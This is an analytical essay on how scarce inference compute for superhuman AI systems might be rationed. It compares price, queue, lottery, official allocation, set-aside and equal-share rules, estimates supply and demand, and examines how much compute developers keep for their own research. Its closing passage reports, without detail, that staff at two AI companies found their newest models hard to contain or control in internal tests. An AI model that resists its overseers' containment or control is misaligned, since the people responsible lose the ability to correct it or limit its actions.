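# Rationing scarce inference compute for superhuman AI systems

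## What is being rationed and how the mechanisms differ

Inference is running a trained AI model to answer requests, as distinct from training, the earlier process of building the model. Inference compute is the computing power this requires, that is, specialised chips in data centres and the electricity to run them. If the first AI systems to outperform human experts need a great deal of it for every question, their owners will have to refuse or delay most requests. Some rule will then determine whose questions get answered, even if nobody chose it deliberately, and rationing here means any such rule.

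A superhuman system, as the term is used here, beats the best human experts on the kind of question at hand, so the same system may be superhuman in one field and ordinary in another. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system can meet that standard and still lose to the leading specialist in a given field. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* announcement put AI models ahead of "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The superhuman threshold matters for rationing because a claimant denied access to a human-level system can hire a person instead, while one denied access to a superhuman system may have no other way to get the answer.

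### Why each answer uses up capacity

A language model produces its output in tokens, small chunks of text often shorter than a word. To generate each token, the chips run a new calculation using the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. Each calculation depends on the tokens before it, so an answer takes time to produce, and the chips draw power throughout. One group of chips can serve many users at once, but beyond some limit an extra user either waits or slows down everyone else.

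In *Cut Off*, a 2026 essay on access to the most advanced models, Leicht points out that a software firm can supply one more licence at very low cost, whereas an AI firm must find chips for every further thousand tokens. Leicht calls providing access "a zero-sum game", but this is true only when the chips are fully used. When some are idle, a provider can serve another user without taking compute from anyone else. Idle chips may be uncommon, since Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

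Hard questions take far more compute than easy ones. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which uses tokens like any other text. An operator can also run many copies of a model as agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks in several steps, with each copy working on part of the problem and reading what the others produce. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, an operator with twice the inference compute can run twice as many AI researchers or let each one reason for twice as long.

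In April 2026 Anthropic set a price of $125 per million output tokens for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. At that rate, running a thousand agents that each write ten million tokens costs $1.25m, excluding the charge for the text they read.

From here on, the unit of rationing is a run, which is one long investigation of one question by a superhuman system. Treating runs as fixed in length leaves out another form of rationing, in which a provider short of chips could halve the length of every investigation and serve twice as many people. Users would find this harder to detect than a refusal, because a shallow answer and a thorough one can look much alike to someone who could not have worked out either.

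### Rationing and access restriction

Providers also turn users away because a system would be dangerous in their hands. This is access restriction, which would continue even if providers had spare chips, whereas rationing would end.

Two episodes from June 2026 illustrate the difference. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company complied by switching off both models for every customer, but disputed that the weakness behind the order was serious, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The suspension was unrelated to chip supply. Fortune (2026) reported that the company restored global access at the end of the month, after the government had relaxed the controls.

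Subscribers' access to Fable 5 is the opposite case. Anthropic originally planned to include the model in its flat-fee plans only until 22 June, then charge subscribers by the token. It aimed to return the model to the plans "when sufficient capacity allows us to do so" (quoted in Engadget, *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*). Anthropic later extended the deadline more than once. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows these releases, reported in July that subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and that the company's original reason for the limit was a shortage of compute.

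Claude Mythos Preview is harder to classify. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but declined to release it to the public. The company gave access for defensive security work to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the model, attributes the decision "largely" to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and states in a footnote that the company's scaling policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities, did not require it. The decision was therefore a judgement by the company's leadership, which left outsiders room to suspect further reasons.

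They had some grounds. In late March a configuration error exposed a draft of the announcement, which Nolan (2026) described for Fortune in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. The draft said that access would start with defenders because of the danger of cyberattacks, and that the model was expensive to run and not ready for general release. According to fuller quotations from the drafts in The Decoder, a technology news site, the model was "very expensive for us to serve", and Anthropic was working to make it "much more efficient before any general release".

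The question became political when Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos and the White House objected. Officials cited security. They also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors and feared that new users would crowd out the government's own use of the model, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Bloomberg separately confirmed the objection with an official, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. In a statement to Axios, quoted in *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic said, "Compute is not a constraint".

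Both sides had an interest in their version, since a company that sells AI does not like to advertise a chip shortage and an agency that already has access gains from keeping others out. Their claims could also both be true. Anthropic was answering a question about 70 organisations, and a firm with ample chips for 120 users may have far too few for the general public.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that pass risky requests in fields such as cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to" greater confidence in the safeguards. This supports the view that danger was the reason for the earlier restriction.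 But Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, compared with $125 for Mythos Preview, which suggests that the newer model was also cheaper to serve. Because safeguards and running costs had both improved in the same two months, the release date doesn't establish which one had delayed general release.

The danger of Mythos Preview seems to have been reason enough to keep it from the public, but a shortage of chips would probably have forced some rationing anyway. The strongest evidence that chips would have been a constraint is the subscription limits on Fable 5, a model of the same class. Anthropic had by then judged it safe enough for everyone, but still could not promise subscribers unlimited use. The dispute over the 70 organisations was also partly about rationing, whatever Anthropic's motives, because one user was trying to protect its own supply by opposing the admission of others.

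Refusing access for security reasons and refusing it for lack of compute call for different remedies. Leicht expects security, compute and government involvement to reinforce one another in narrowing access, but proposes stronger defences against misuse for the first and more data centres for the second. More data centres would not help a user whom the provider considers dangerous. An allocator that wants to favour its allies can also say it is refusing everybody else for safety reasons, and Leicht expects the US government, once it controls access, to use that control for wider political ends. A user may also face both limits in turn. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a verification programme with three tiers of access for security professionals, and a user might pass a check of that kind and then find that no capacity is left.

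### Six ways to ration

Once the dangerous requests are out, six basic rules can divide what remains.

- Price: the provider sells runs to those who will pay most, ideally at the clearing price, the price at which the runs demanded equal the runs available.
- Queue: the provider serves requests in order of arrival, so claimants pay in waiting time.
- Lottery: the provider draws the successful requests at random from all those eligible.
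- Allocation by officials: people with authority over the system, whether civil servants, a scientific committee or the developer's own staff, compare the requests and pick.
- Set-aside: a part of capacity is open only to a named group, and some further rule divides it within the group.
- Equal share: every person or body holds an entitlement to the same amount of compute, which holders may or may not be free to sell.

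Real schemes mix these mechanisms. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff chose the users, which is allocation by officials even though they worked for a private company. Anthropic later said that the next round would prioritize additional providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers. The company also committed up to $100m in free usage, so a poor open-source project and a large bank could both afford the model in the first phase. After that phase, Anthropic planned to allocate access by price.

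The mechanisms differ most in what information the allocator needs. A lottery requires only a list of eligible claimants, while an auction also requires bids. Allocating runs to where they will do the most good requires an estimate of the benefit of every request, which is by far the hardest information to get.

### Why the rule may have to come before the advice

People may need to decide how to share out access to superhuman AI before it exists to advise them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against leaving every problem except AI safety for AI to solve. They accept waiting in some cases, such as the search for drug candidates, where working by hand today gains little if AI will soon do it far faster. But they argue that other choices must be made sooner, and they list access to superintelligent assistance among the things that early work can change. Those with access might be only the leaders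 of AI companies, or influential people in a single country, or nearly everyone. If the group is small, they warn, the rest of society may find it difficult to hold its members to account.

Several of their reasons carry over to rationing. Early norms tend to last. The last significant international agreement on outer space stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. New institutions and treaties take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily shorten that by much. Agreement is also easier before anyone knows who will win. In their example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. Holders of scarce runs would be in the same position as the winner, and the White House's objection to the 70 organisations is a small early example of how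 they might behave.

Asking a superhuman system how to ration its runs is circular, because the question itself uses a run that someone must already have allocated. It may be sensible to spend the first run on this question, since dividing thousands of runs well is worth far more than one run. But whoever orders that run also frames the question and decides whether to publish the answer. The answer also would not bind users who already hold capacity and prefer the existing arrangement.

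The shortage might be brief, but it could still matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that falling costs and additional hardware could together increase the number of AI systems running at a given level of ability about 25-fold a year, which would double the supply in under three months. But they also think that having help from such systems even a few months sooner could be enormously useful while events are moving fast.

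### The ten-run example

The following hypothetical case is for comparing the six rules on the same facts. A provider has ten runs available. Four claimants have passed every safety check, and each wants five runs, so requests total 20.

| Claimant | Runs wanted | Willingness to pay per run | Social benefit per run | Social benefit of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | 5 | $50m | $5m | $25m |
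| Drug company | 5 | $30m | $100m | $500m |
| Poor country's health ministry | 5 | $2m | $80m | $400m |
| Pool of public applicants | 5 | $0.1m | $10m | $50m |

Willingness to pay is the most that a claimant would pay for a run, and it depends on the claimant's wealth as well as on the value of the answer. Social benefit is what the run is worth to everyone it affects. The two differ in every row. Most of the trading firm's gain would come from other traders' losses, so a run worth $50m to the firm has a social benefit of only $5m. The drug company cannot capture all the value of a new medicine because much of it goes to patients. The ministry and the public applicants would pay more if they had more money.

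The total benefit is highest, at $900m, if the drug company and the ministry get five runs each. It is lowest, at $75m, if the trading firm and the public pool get them instead. With 20 runs, the provider could serve everybody, for a total of $975m. The shortage therefore costs at least $75m in this case, and dividing the ten runs badly can add up to $825m to that loss.

The example simplifies reality by assuming that each claimant's fifth run is worth as much as its first, that every run is the same size, and that dollars measure benefit equally well for rich and poor, though many people would dispute that last assumption. The largest simplification is the column of social benefits, which no real allocator can observe. Nobody knows what an investigation is worth until it has found something, and often not for years afterwards. Claimants have an incentive to exaggerate, and the patients who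 would benefit from a medicine don't apply for runs. A provider can learn something about willingness to pay by asking for bids, but it has to guess at the social benefits or use a rule that doesn't depend on them.

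## Whether early superhuman systems would be scarce

The ten-run example assumes a shortage. In practice, a shortage would occur only if developers reach superhuman performance by using a great deal of inference compute on each question, demand for that compute outgrows supply, and the gap lasts long enough for the choice of rationing rule to matter.

### Buying performance with inference

For several years developers improved their models mainly through pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model whose scores on a difficult mathematics test also rose with the amount of compute it used while answering. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, worked through the consequences in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) and offered a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds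 of spending:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under this rule, giving a model 100 times as much inference per question (two orders of magnitude) is equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude more pre-training, or about 25 times as much training compute. The rule's multiplier of 0.7 is a rough midpoint. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a revised version for the Centre for the Governance of AI, instead gives a range in which ten times the inference can be equivalent to three to ten times the pre-training. The gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

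How scarce early superhuman systems would be depends on how many copies the available chips can run. A developer can serve a model on the same chips that trained it, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the number of simultaneous copies in the millions. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can work on only 1% as many tasks at once, so a million copies become 10,000. Ord adds that one could also think of the million copies as running 100 times more slowly, which reduces the work done per day by the same amount. This probably overstates the gap between such a model and one that had become equally good through pre-training alone, because the latter would tend to be larger, and larger models also need more compute to serve, as the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

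Ord expected the first human-level systems to cost more for the same reason, perhaps more than the wages of the people they could replace. Few employers would buy such a system while they could hire a person for less. Wages do not limit the price of a superhuman system in this way, and customers might pay anything up to the value of its answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an infrastructure summit in March 2026 that models may "someday" spend billions of dollars on a single valuable problem, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*.

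The evidence that more inference compute improves performance is good but imperfect. Ord's main example is OpenAI's o3, which used up to 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model and scored as high as 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Earlier small models had scored 13% or less. But o3 was also newer and better trained, so inference compute doesn't explain all of the improvement.

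Anthropic's tests on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, offer a cleaner comparison, as reported by claudefa.st, a site about Anthropic's coding tools. When Claude Fable 5 delegated the reading to a cheaper model, it got 86.8% of the answers right at $18.53 per problem. The more expensive arrangement got 90.8% right at $40.56. The extra four percentage points more than doubled the cost per problem, as one would expect if the best answers also take the most chip time.

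Better engineering can also reduce the compute a system needs. According to OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), by Sarah Friar, changes to how GPT-5.6 Sol kept track of its earlier reasoning raised its score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model itself was unchanged, and it used one-sixth as many output tokens. Some of the compute an early superhuman system uses may therefore be waste that its developer can remove within months.

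In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, announced the most famous superhuman result so far, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The community around Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that computing power was central to the proof, but notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much he used. The title may well be right, although the argument rests mostly on the fact that Alpöge works at Anthropic.

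Public prices give a better idea of what large runs cost now. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the model at $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the thousand-agent job would cost $400,000, down from $1.25m at the April price of Claude Mythos Preview. Thousands of companies could afford that, but few individuals could.

Ord also points out that extra inference helps some tasks far more than others. It helps most when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and when the task would take a person a long time. Users have little reason to compete for long runs on tasks that gain little from them. The shortage would therefore be worst in the fields where AI is already furthest ahead of people.

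### Whether demand outgrows supply

Sevilla's estimate of world capacity, which the research group Epoch AI published in May 2026, covers the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Sevilla assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch's index.

To produce a token, a rack of 72 such chips must read the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from memory. One reading serves a whole batch of users, so extra users add little work at first. But the rack must also process and store each user's text, which takes more work the longer the text is. In the basic calculation, a rack gains from serving more users at once, up to about 870 if each request contains 8,000 tokens of input and about 130 if each contains 25,000. Sevilla calibrated the calculation against 111 test runs on real hardware, which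 lowered the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

By this estimate, all the chips together would produce 20 billion output tokens per second with short requests, 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, and 500 million with 128,000. Superhuman runs would probably fall near the low end of this range, because an agent on a long investigation has to keep a lot of material in context. The chips might therefore support relatively few such investigations, even though they could easily answer the world's everyday questions.

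Sevilla expects this capacity to grow about 3.4 times a year as firms install more and better chips. The demand estimates rely on rougher proxies. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, and so has an estimate of the total for all providers. Sevilla also estimates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Today's chips would struggle to supply that if the requests were long.

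If supply and demand were equal now and both trends continued, the chips would meet 34% of demand at today's prices after one year and 12% after two. Rising prices would limit this gap by leading some users to give up or switch to smaller models.

The tenfold growth is in tokens that providers actually processed, so they must have found the capacity somewhere, whether in idle chips, more efficient software or smaller models. The supply figure holds model size fixed and leaves out software gains, which weakens the comparison. Sevilla acknowledges much of this, and says that nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the traffic are. The estimate also treats every chip as available to users, although developers keep a large share for their own research. On balance, the estimate indicates that a shortage of capacity for large models is likely, but it does not show that demand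 for them is growing three times as fast as supply.

### The market in autumn 2026

Since then the shortage has eased in parts of the market. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in late November the research firm SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs of a "broader pricing cooldown" in Nvidia's AI chips. SpaceX, which rents out chips to AI firms, had cut its rate for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200 chips, and SpaceX was offering them to new tenants at about 23% below the market rate.

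The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to sublet rented servers.

It is too early to call this a glut. Parekh also reports that rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, were still 48% higher than in late August, even after falling about 9% from their peak. Anthropic may have returned the H200s because it had newer chips to use. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk has an interest in saying so, and even if he is right, his claim may be more relevant to training than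 to inference, which operators can spread over separate sites much more easily.

Anthropic's token prices fell 49% over the same three months in which B200 rents rose 48%. If Anthropic had paid those rents and kept its profit margin, each chip would have had to produce almost three times as many tokens. The company may have long leases at older rents, or may have accepted a smaller margin, so the actual gain in output per chip could be smaller. Much of the price cut probably came from a lower charge for rereading text that a model has already processed. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a 75% cut in that charge in September, with the base price unchanged. Long-running agents reread a lot of text, so the runs most exposed to a shortage benefited most.

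### Flooding the market

Altman's answer to scarcity is to build more compute. He told the summit that if there is too little, either the price rises and compute "goes to rich people", or society plans its use centrally, which he thinks nearly always turns out badly. He said the best course is "to just flood the market", which, if it worked, would remove the need to choose between rationing rules.

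But supply cannot respond that quickly. Heim describes a chain of industries in which each supplier fears building too much. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, needs to keep its factories about 80% full to survive. Makers of gas turbines saw flat demand for a decade before AI firms asked them for several times their usual output, and only a handful of companies can build memory factories. According to Parekh, JPMorgan expected AI chip shipments to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. That is 43% more chips, and each will probably be faster, but supply would still be far from abundant. Altman said he was "hoping for a miracle" in efficiency to allow time for construction.

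AI companies must pay for their data centres, so they also have little reason to build so much that chips stand idle. Compute would be abundant only if somebody paid for that spare capacity. Four months after Altman's remarks, Friar wrote that OpenAI's objective "is not to build the most infrastructure" but to deploy the right capacity against credible demand. Customers with the billion-dollar problems that Altman forecasts could also absorb a very large addition to supply. More construction would still make any shortage smaller and shorter, but it is much less likely to prevent one in the first months of a new system.

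### How long a shortage would last

Suppose that a run costs C when a system first appears, that people treat it as a routine purchase once it costs c, and that its cost falls by a factor of f each year. Then

years = ln(C/c) / ln(f)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a run that starts at $1m and has to reach $1,000, C/c is 1,000 and its logarithm is 6.9. If costs fall tenfold a year, the divisor is 2.3 and the wait is 3 years. If they fall threefold, the divisor is 1.1 and the wait is 6.3 years.

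| Fall in cost each year | From $1m to $1,000 | From $100m to $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 10.5 years |
| 7-fold | 3.5 years | 5.9 years |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

Recent rates have been toward the fast end. *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, a Chinese account by 龙 of a podcast interview, reports that Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said the cost of inference at equal quality falls about 60-fold a year. Altman said that getting the same answer to a hard problem became about 1,000 times cheaper between o1 and GPT-5.4, over roughly 16 months. At that rate, the million-dollar run would cost $1,000 after 16 months. Altman prefaced the figure by saying that people cite whichever efficiency statistic they like, so it is probably one of the more flattering ones.

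Anthropic's list prices suggest a slower fall. Output from its most capable model cost $125 per million tokens in April 2026 and $40 in November, a rate of about sevenfold a year. This compares a product for selected partners with one on general sale, and it ignores that the later model is better and may need fewer tokens for the same job. Together, these rates suggest that a million-dollar run would stay too expensive for ordinary users for one to four years. If costs fall tenfold annually, each extra factor of ten in the starting cost adds another year.

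The length of the wait depends a good deal on the choice of $1,000 as the target. A large hospital might consider $100,000 a routine expense for an important question, and if the price fell tenfold a year, it would wait one year instead of three.

The formula measures affordability, not the number of requests a provider must refuse. In the ten-run example, the provider only needs to double its capacity to meet every request. If the compute needed per run falls tenfold a year, the same chips can supply 20 runs in less than four months. If it falls threefold a year, this takes under eight months. Both estimates assume that the number of requests stays fixed. If requests triple each year while capacity grows tenfold, the gap closes in about seven months, but it never closes if requests also grow tenfold.

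Patel expects something like the last case. He argues that new models enlarge the range of useful tasks faster than the world adds compute, so the shortage will continue even as each answer gets cheaper. This mechanism is real, and the growth in AI use so far fits it, but demand may not always grow faster than compute. The November report of cooling prices came from Patel's own firm.

### Why the newest system can stay scarce while older ones become cheap

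Distillation is the most direct way for a developer to reduce the compute an ability requires. The developer lets a model work at length on many problems, then trains a second model to give answers of the same quality without the lengthy work. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. A neural network proposed moves, a search procedure used the network thousands of times to find better ones, and DeepMind trained the network to predict what the search would choose. DeepMind then repeated the cycle.

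After 40 days the program had an estimated rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055. Distillation had produced a professional-level player that needed very little inference, but the program still had to search during the game to surpass the best humans.

Go is only one game, and later language models may behave differently. In October 2025, Ord thought it unclear whether repeated distillation would work for them at all. If the pattern held, expert-level answers would require little compute well before superhuman ones did. Distillation also requires compute upfront, because the developer has to run the compute-intensive system many times to produce the training data.

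Sevilla is optimistic about ordinary users for a related reason: smaller models improve so fast that those of tomorrow will "quickly match today's frontier". For example, Kimi K2.6 scored close to what GPT-5 had achieved in August 2025 and cost $4 per million output tokens, 7.5 times less than GPT-5.5, the stronger model OpenAI released in April 2026. Kimi K2.6 served users well if GPT-5 could answer their questions. But it scored 8 points below GPT-5.5 on Epoch's index, and users who needed the stronger model had to pay its higher price.

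Suppose developers release a new system every year, and a run on each one costs $1m at launch, with the cost then falling tenfold a year. In any given year, customers would pay $1m for a run on the newest system, $100,000 for last year's, $10,000 for the one before and $1,000 for the one before that. The newest system would always cost $1m a run, even though each system becomes cheap within three years. The launch cost may not fall, because developers that learn to run their models more cheaply can use the savings to let the next one work longer on harder questions.

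Current prices somewhat fit this pattern. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $20 per million output tokens and the newer GPT-6 Sol at $10, but GPT-6 Astra, the tier above, at $50. Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5 in June, the same for Fable 5.1 in September and $40 for Fable 5.2 in November. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents and work for days, so the hardest work can cost more than per-token prices suggest.

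How much a user loses by being a year behind depends on the question. The trading firm in the ten-run example needs a better answer than its rivals have, so last year's system may be worth almost nothing to it. The health ministry could still use a disease-control plan that arrived a year late, although people would fall ill in the meantime.

The longest runs on each new system therefore seem likely to be scarce, even if there is a surplus of chips overall. The shortage might last only a year or two for each system and then recur with the next, so an allocator would need a rule it could apply repeatedly to claimants who remember how it treated them last time.

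## How much the developer keeps for its own use

The company that owns a superhuman system decides how many of its chips serve customers and how many go to training new models, its own research and safety work. Auctions, queues, lotteries and other rationing rules divide only the customers' share. If the provider in the ten-run example has capacity for 30 runs and keeps 20 for itself, it could meet all 20 outside requests by giving up half of what it keeps.

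The developer also runs inference on some of the compute it keeps. When its researchers have a model write code or plan experiments, the model runs on chips that could otherwise serve customers.

### Measured and invented percentages

The best current figure comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $8.945bn on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.286bn, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the compute spending went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. These are shares of spending, which may differ from shares of chip time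 if the company uses cheaper chips for some purposes than for others.

The figures imply that customers paid more than $5 for each dollar of compute spent on serving them. Anthropic was limiting usage at the time because it lacked capacity, so it could presumably have earned more by moving chips from research to serving customers. Its managers may have expected the research to be worth more, or the users it limited may have been flat-fee subscribers who would have paid nothing extra.

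The evidence for OpenAI is less direct. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that roughly half of the company's 2025 compute went to research and development and half to inference for its products, with a larger share for research in 2024. Epoch AI estimated total compute from OpenAI's disclosed electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and based the split on reported figures.

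The more precise percentages in circulation are only illustrations. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed that AI companies regularly publish how they use their compute, and included an invented example. In it, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research (work that makes models more able), 19% to customers, 4% to programs that check for misuse, 4% to other research, and 2% to serving customers in ways that also feed back into training. The remaining 7% sits idle. The example is close to Anthropic's real split, but it appeared three weeks after the filing and could have been based on it, so the similarity is weak evidence that other companies divide their compute the same way.

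| Case | Customers | Research and development | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Less than half | More than half | Epoch AI's estimate |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Less than a third | Most | Company filing, by spending |
| Dean and Larsen's example | 19% | 68% | Invented |

### What OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI values its researchers' use of AI agents at list prices, which outside customers would pay for the same tokens. In mid-August 2026 the median researcher used more than $600 a day, and one in ten used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave a median of $2,400 a day. The heaviest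 users used as much as $23,000, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

That growth fits Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, and it began well before the summer. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the median OpenAI researcher produced more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role produced 13 times as many.

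When a provider's chips are fully used, the list price is a reasonable measure of the sales it gives up by using some of them itself. Over 250 working days, a thousand researchers at the median would use $600m of AI at list prices, just over 1% of the roughly $50bn that OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. Heavy users raise the average above the median, but the compute costs less than the list price, which includes a profit margin. Even with these adjustments, researchers' agents probably take a small part of the total. Epoch AI found in earlier work that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

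At one doubling a month, a 1% share of compute becomes 64% in six months. OpenAI could not sustain that growth for long without taking chips from experiments, training or customers.

In spring 2026, OpenAI scrapped its video model, Sora, partly to free up compute, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. The freed chips may have gone to other customers rather than to research. Either way, Sora's users lost access, and no individual user could have kept it by offering to pay more.

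### Why research might outbid customers

When a developer uses inference compute for its own research instead of a customer's paid query, it can improve its next model. A better model raises the value of everything the company sells afterwards and improves its chance of staying ahead of competitors. As models get better at AI research, each research run becomes worth more to the developer, possibly more than any customer would pay for the same compute.

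If the provider in the ten-run example expects each research run to bring it $40m, it will sell only to the trading firm, which would pay $50m. Research would displace the claimants with the least money even if it were worth much less. The health ministry and the public applicants would together pay $10.5m for ten runs with a social benefit of $450m, but a provider that expected $3m from each research run would keep all ten.

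Anthropic's plans suggest that it values research in roughly this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI do the research that improves AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis discussed a shift of compute from serving customers to research as AI gets closer to doing that work.

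Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to outbid everyone else for chips. Compute costs them about $10m to $15m per megawatt, while Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50m per megawatt. Firms that earn less from the same chips can't match the rent the two companies are willing to pay. He says about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 is for them.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. To pass half by the end of 2028, they would have to grow between 36% and 49% faster than the world total each year. At 33%, the rate Epoch AI uses as an illustration based on OpenAI's recent growth, they would fall just short. The forecast is aggressive but close to the trend. If it comes true, a user whom both companies turn away will have trouble finding enough chips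 to run a large open model instead.

### What keeps some compute for customers

Developers need customers to pay for the chips. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) states that Anthropic has fixed commitments while its customers can leave at any time. Mowshowitz puts those commitments at roughly $800bn and the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8bn. At that rate, covering them would take almost 12 years of revenue, so Anthropic has to sell far more than it does now.

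This protects customers better over several years than over a few months. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic has $131bn on hand, more than seven times what it would spend on compute in a year at its first-half rate. Even with much larger bills ahead, it could probably afford to reserve a new system for its own research for the first few months, when the system would be scarcest.

Competition can also move resources toward products. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (February 2026), ten current and former employees said OpenAI had shifted resources from experimental work to improving the models behind ChatGPT, under pressure from Google and Anthropic. Several senior staff left over the change. This suggests that research doesn't always take priority, although improving ChatGPT's models is still research and development, and the article doesn't establish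 that customers got more chips.

A developer that withheld its best model would lose business to a competitor selling a comparable one, but only if the competitor had spare capacity to serve those customers. Competing also makes both developers want more chips for research, and both could satisfy most customers with smaller or older models. Competition is therefore more likely to preserve access to good models in general than to the longest runs on the newest system.

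Outsiders also gain something from internal research. If the provider in the ten-run example used its own runs to find a way to halve the compute each run needs, it could meet all 20 requests with the chips it already sets aside for customers. Customers would have to wait for the result, and the provider might use the saved compute for more research.

### Keeping the newest models inside

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be made public safely, because the models had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

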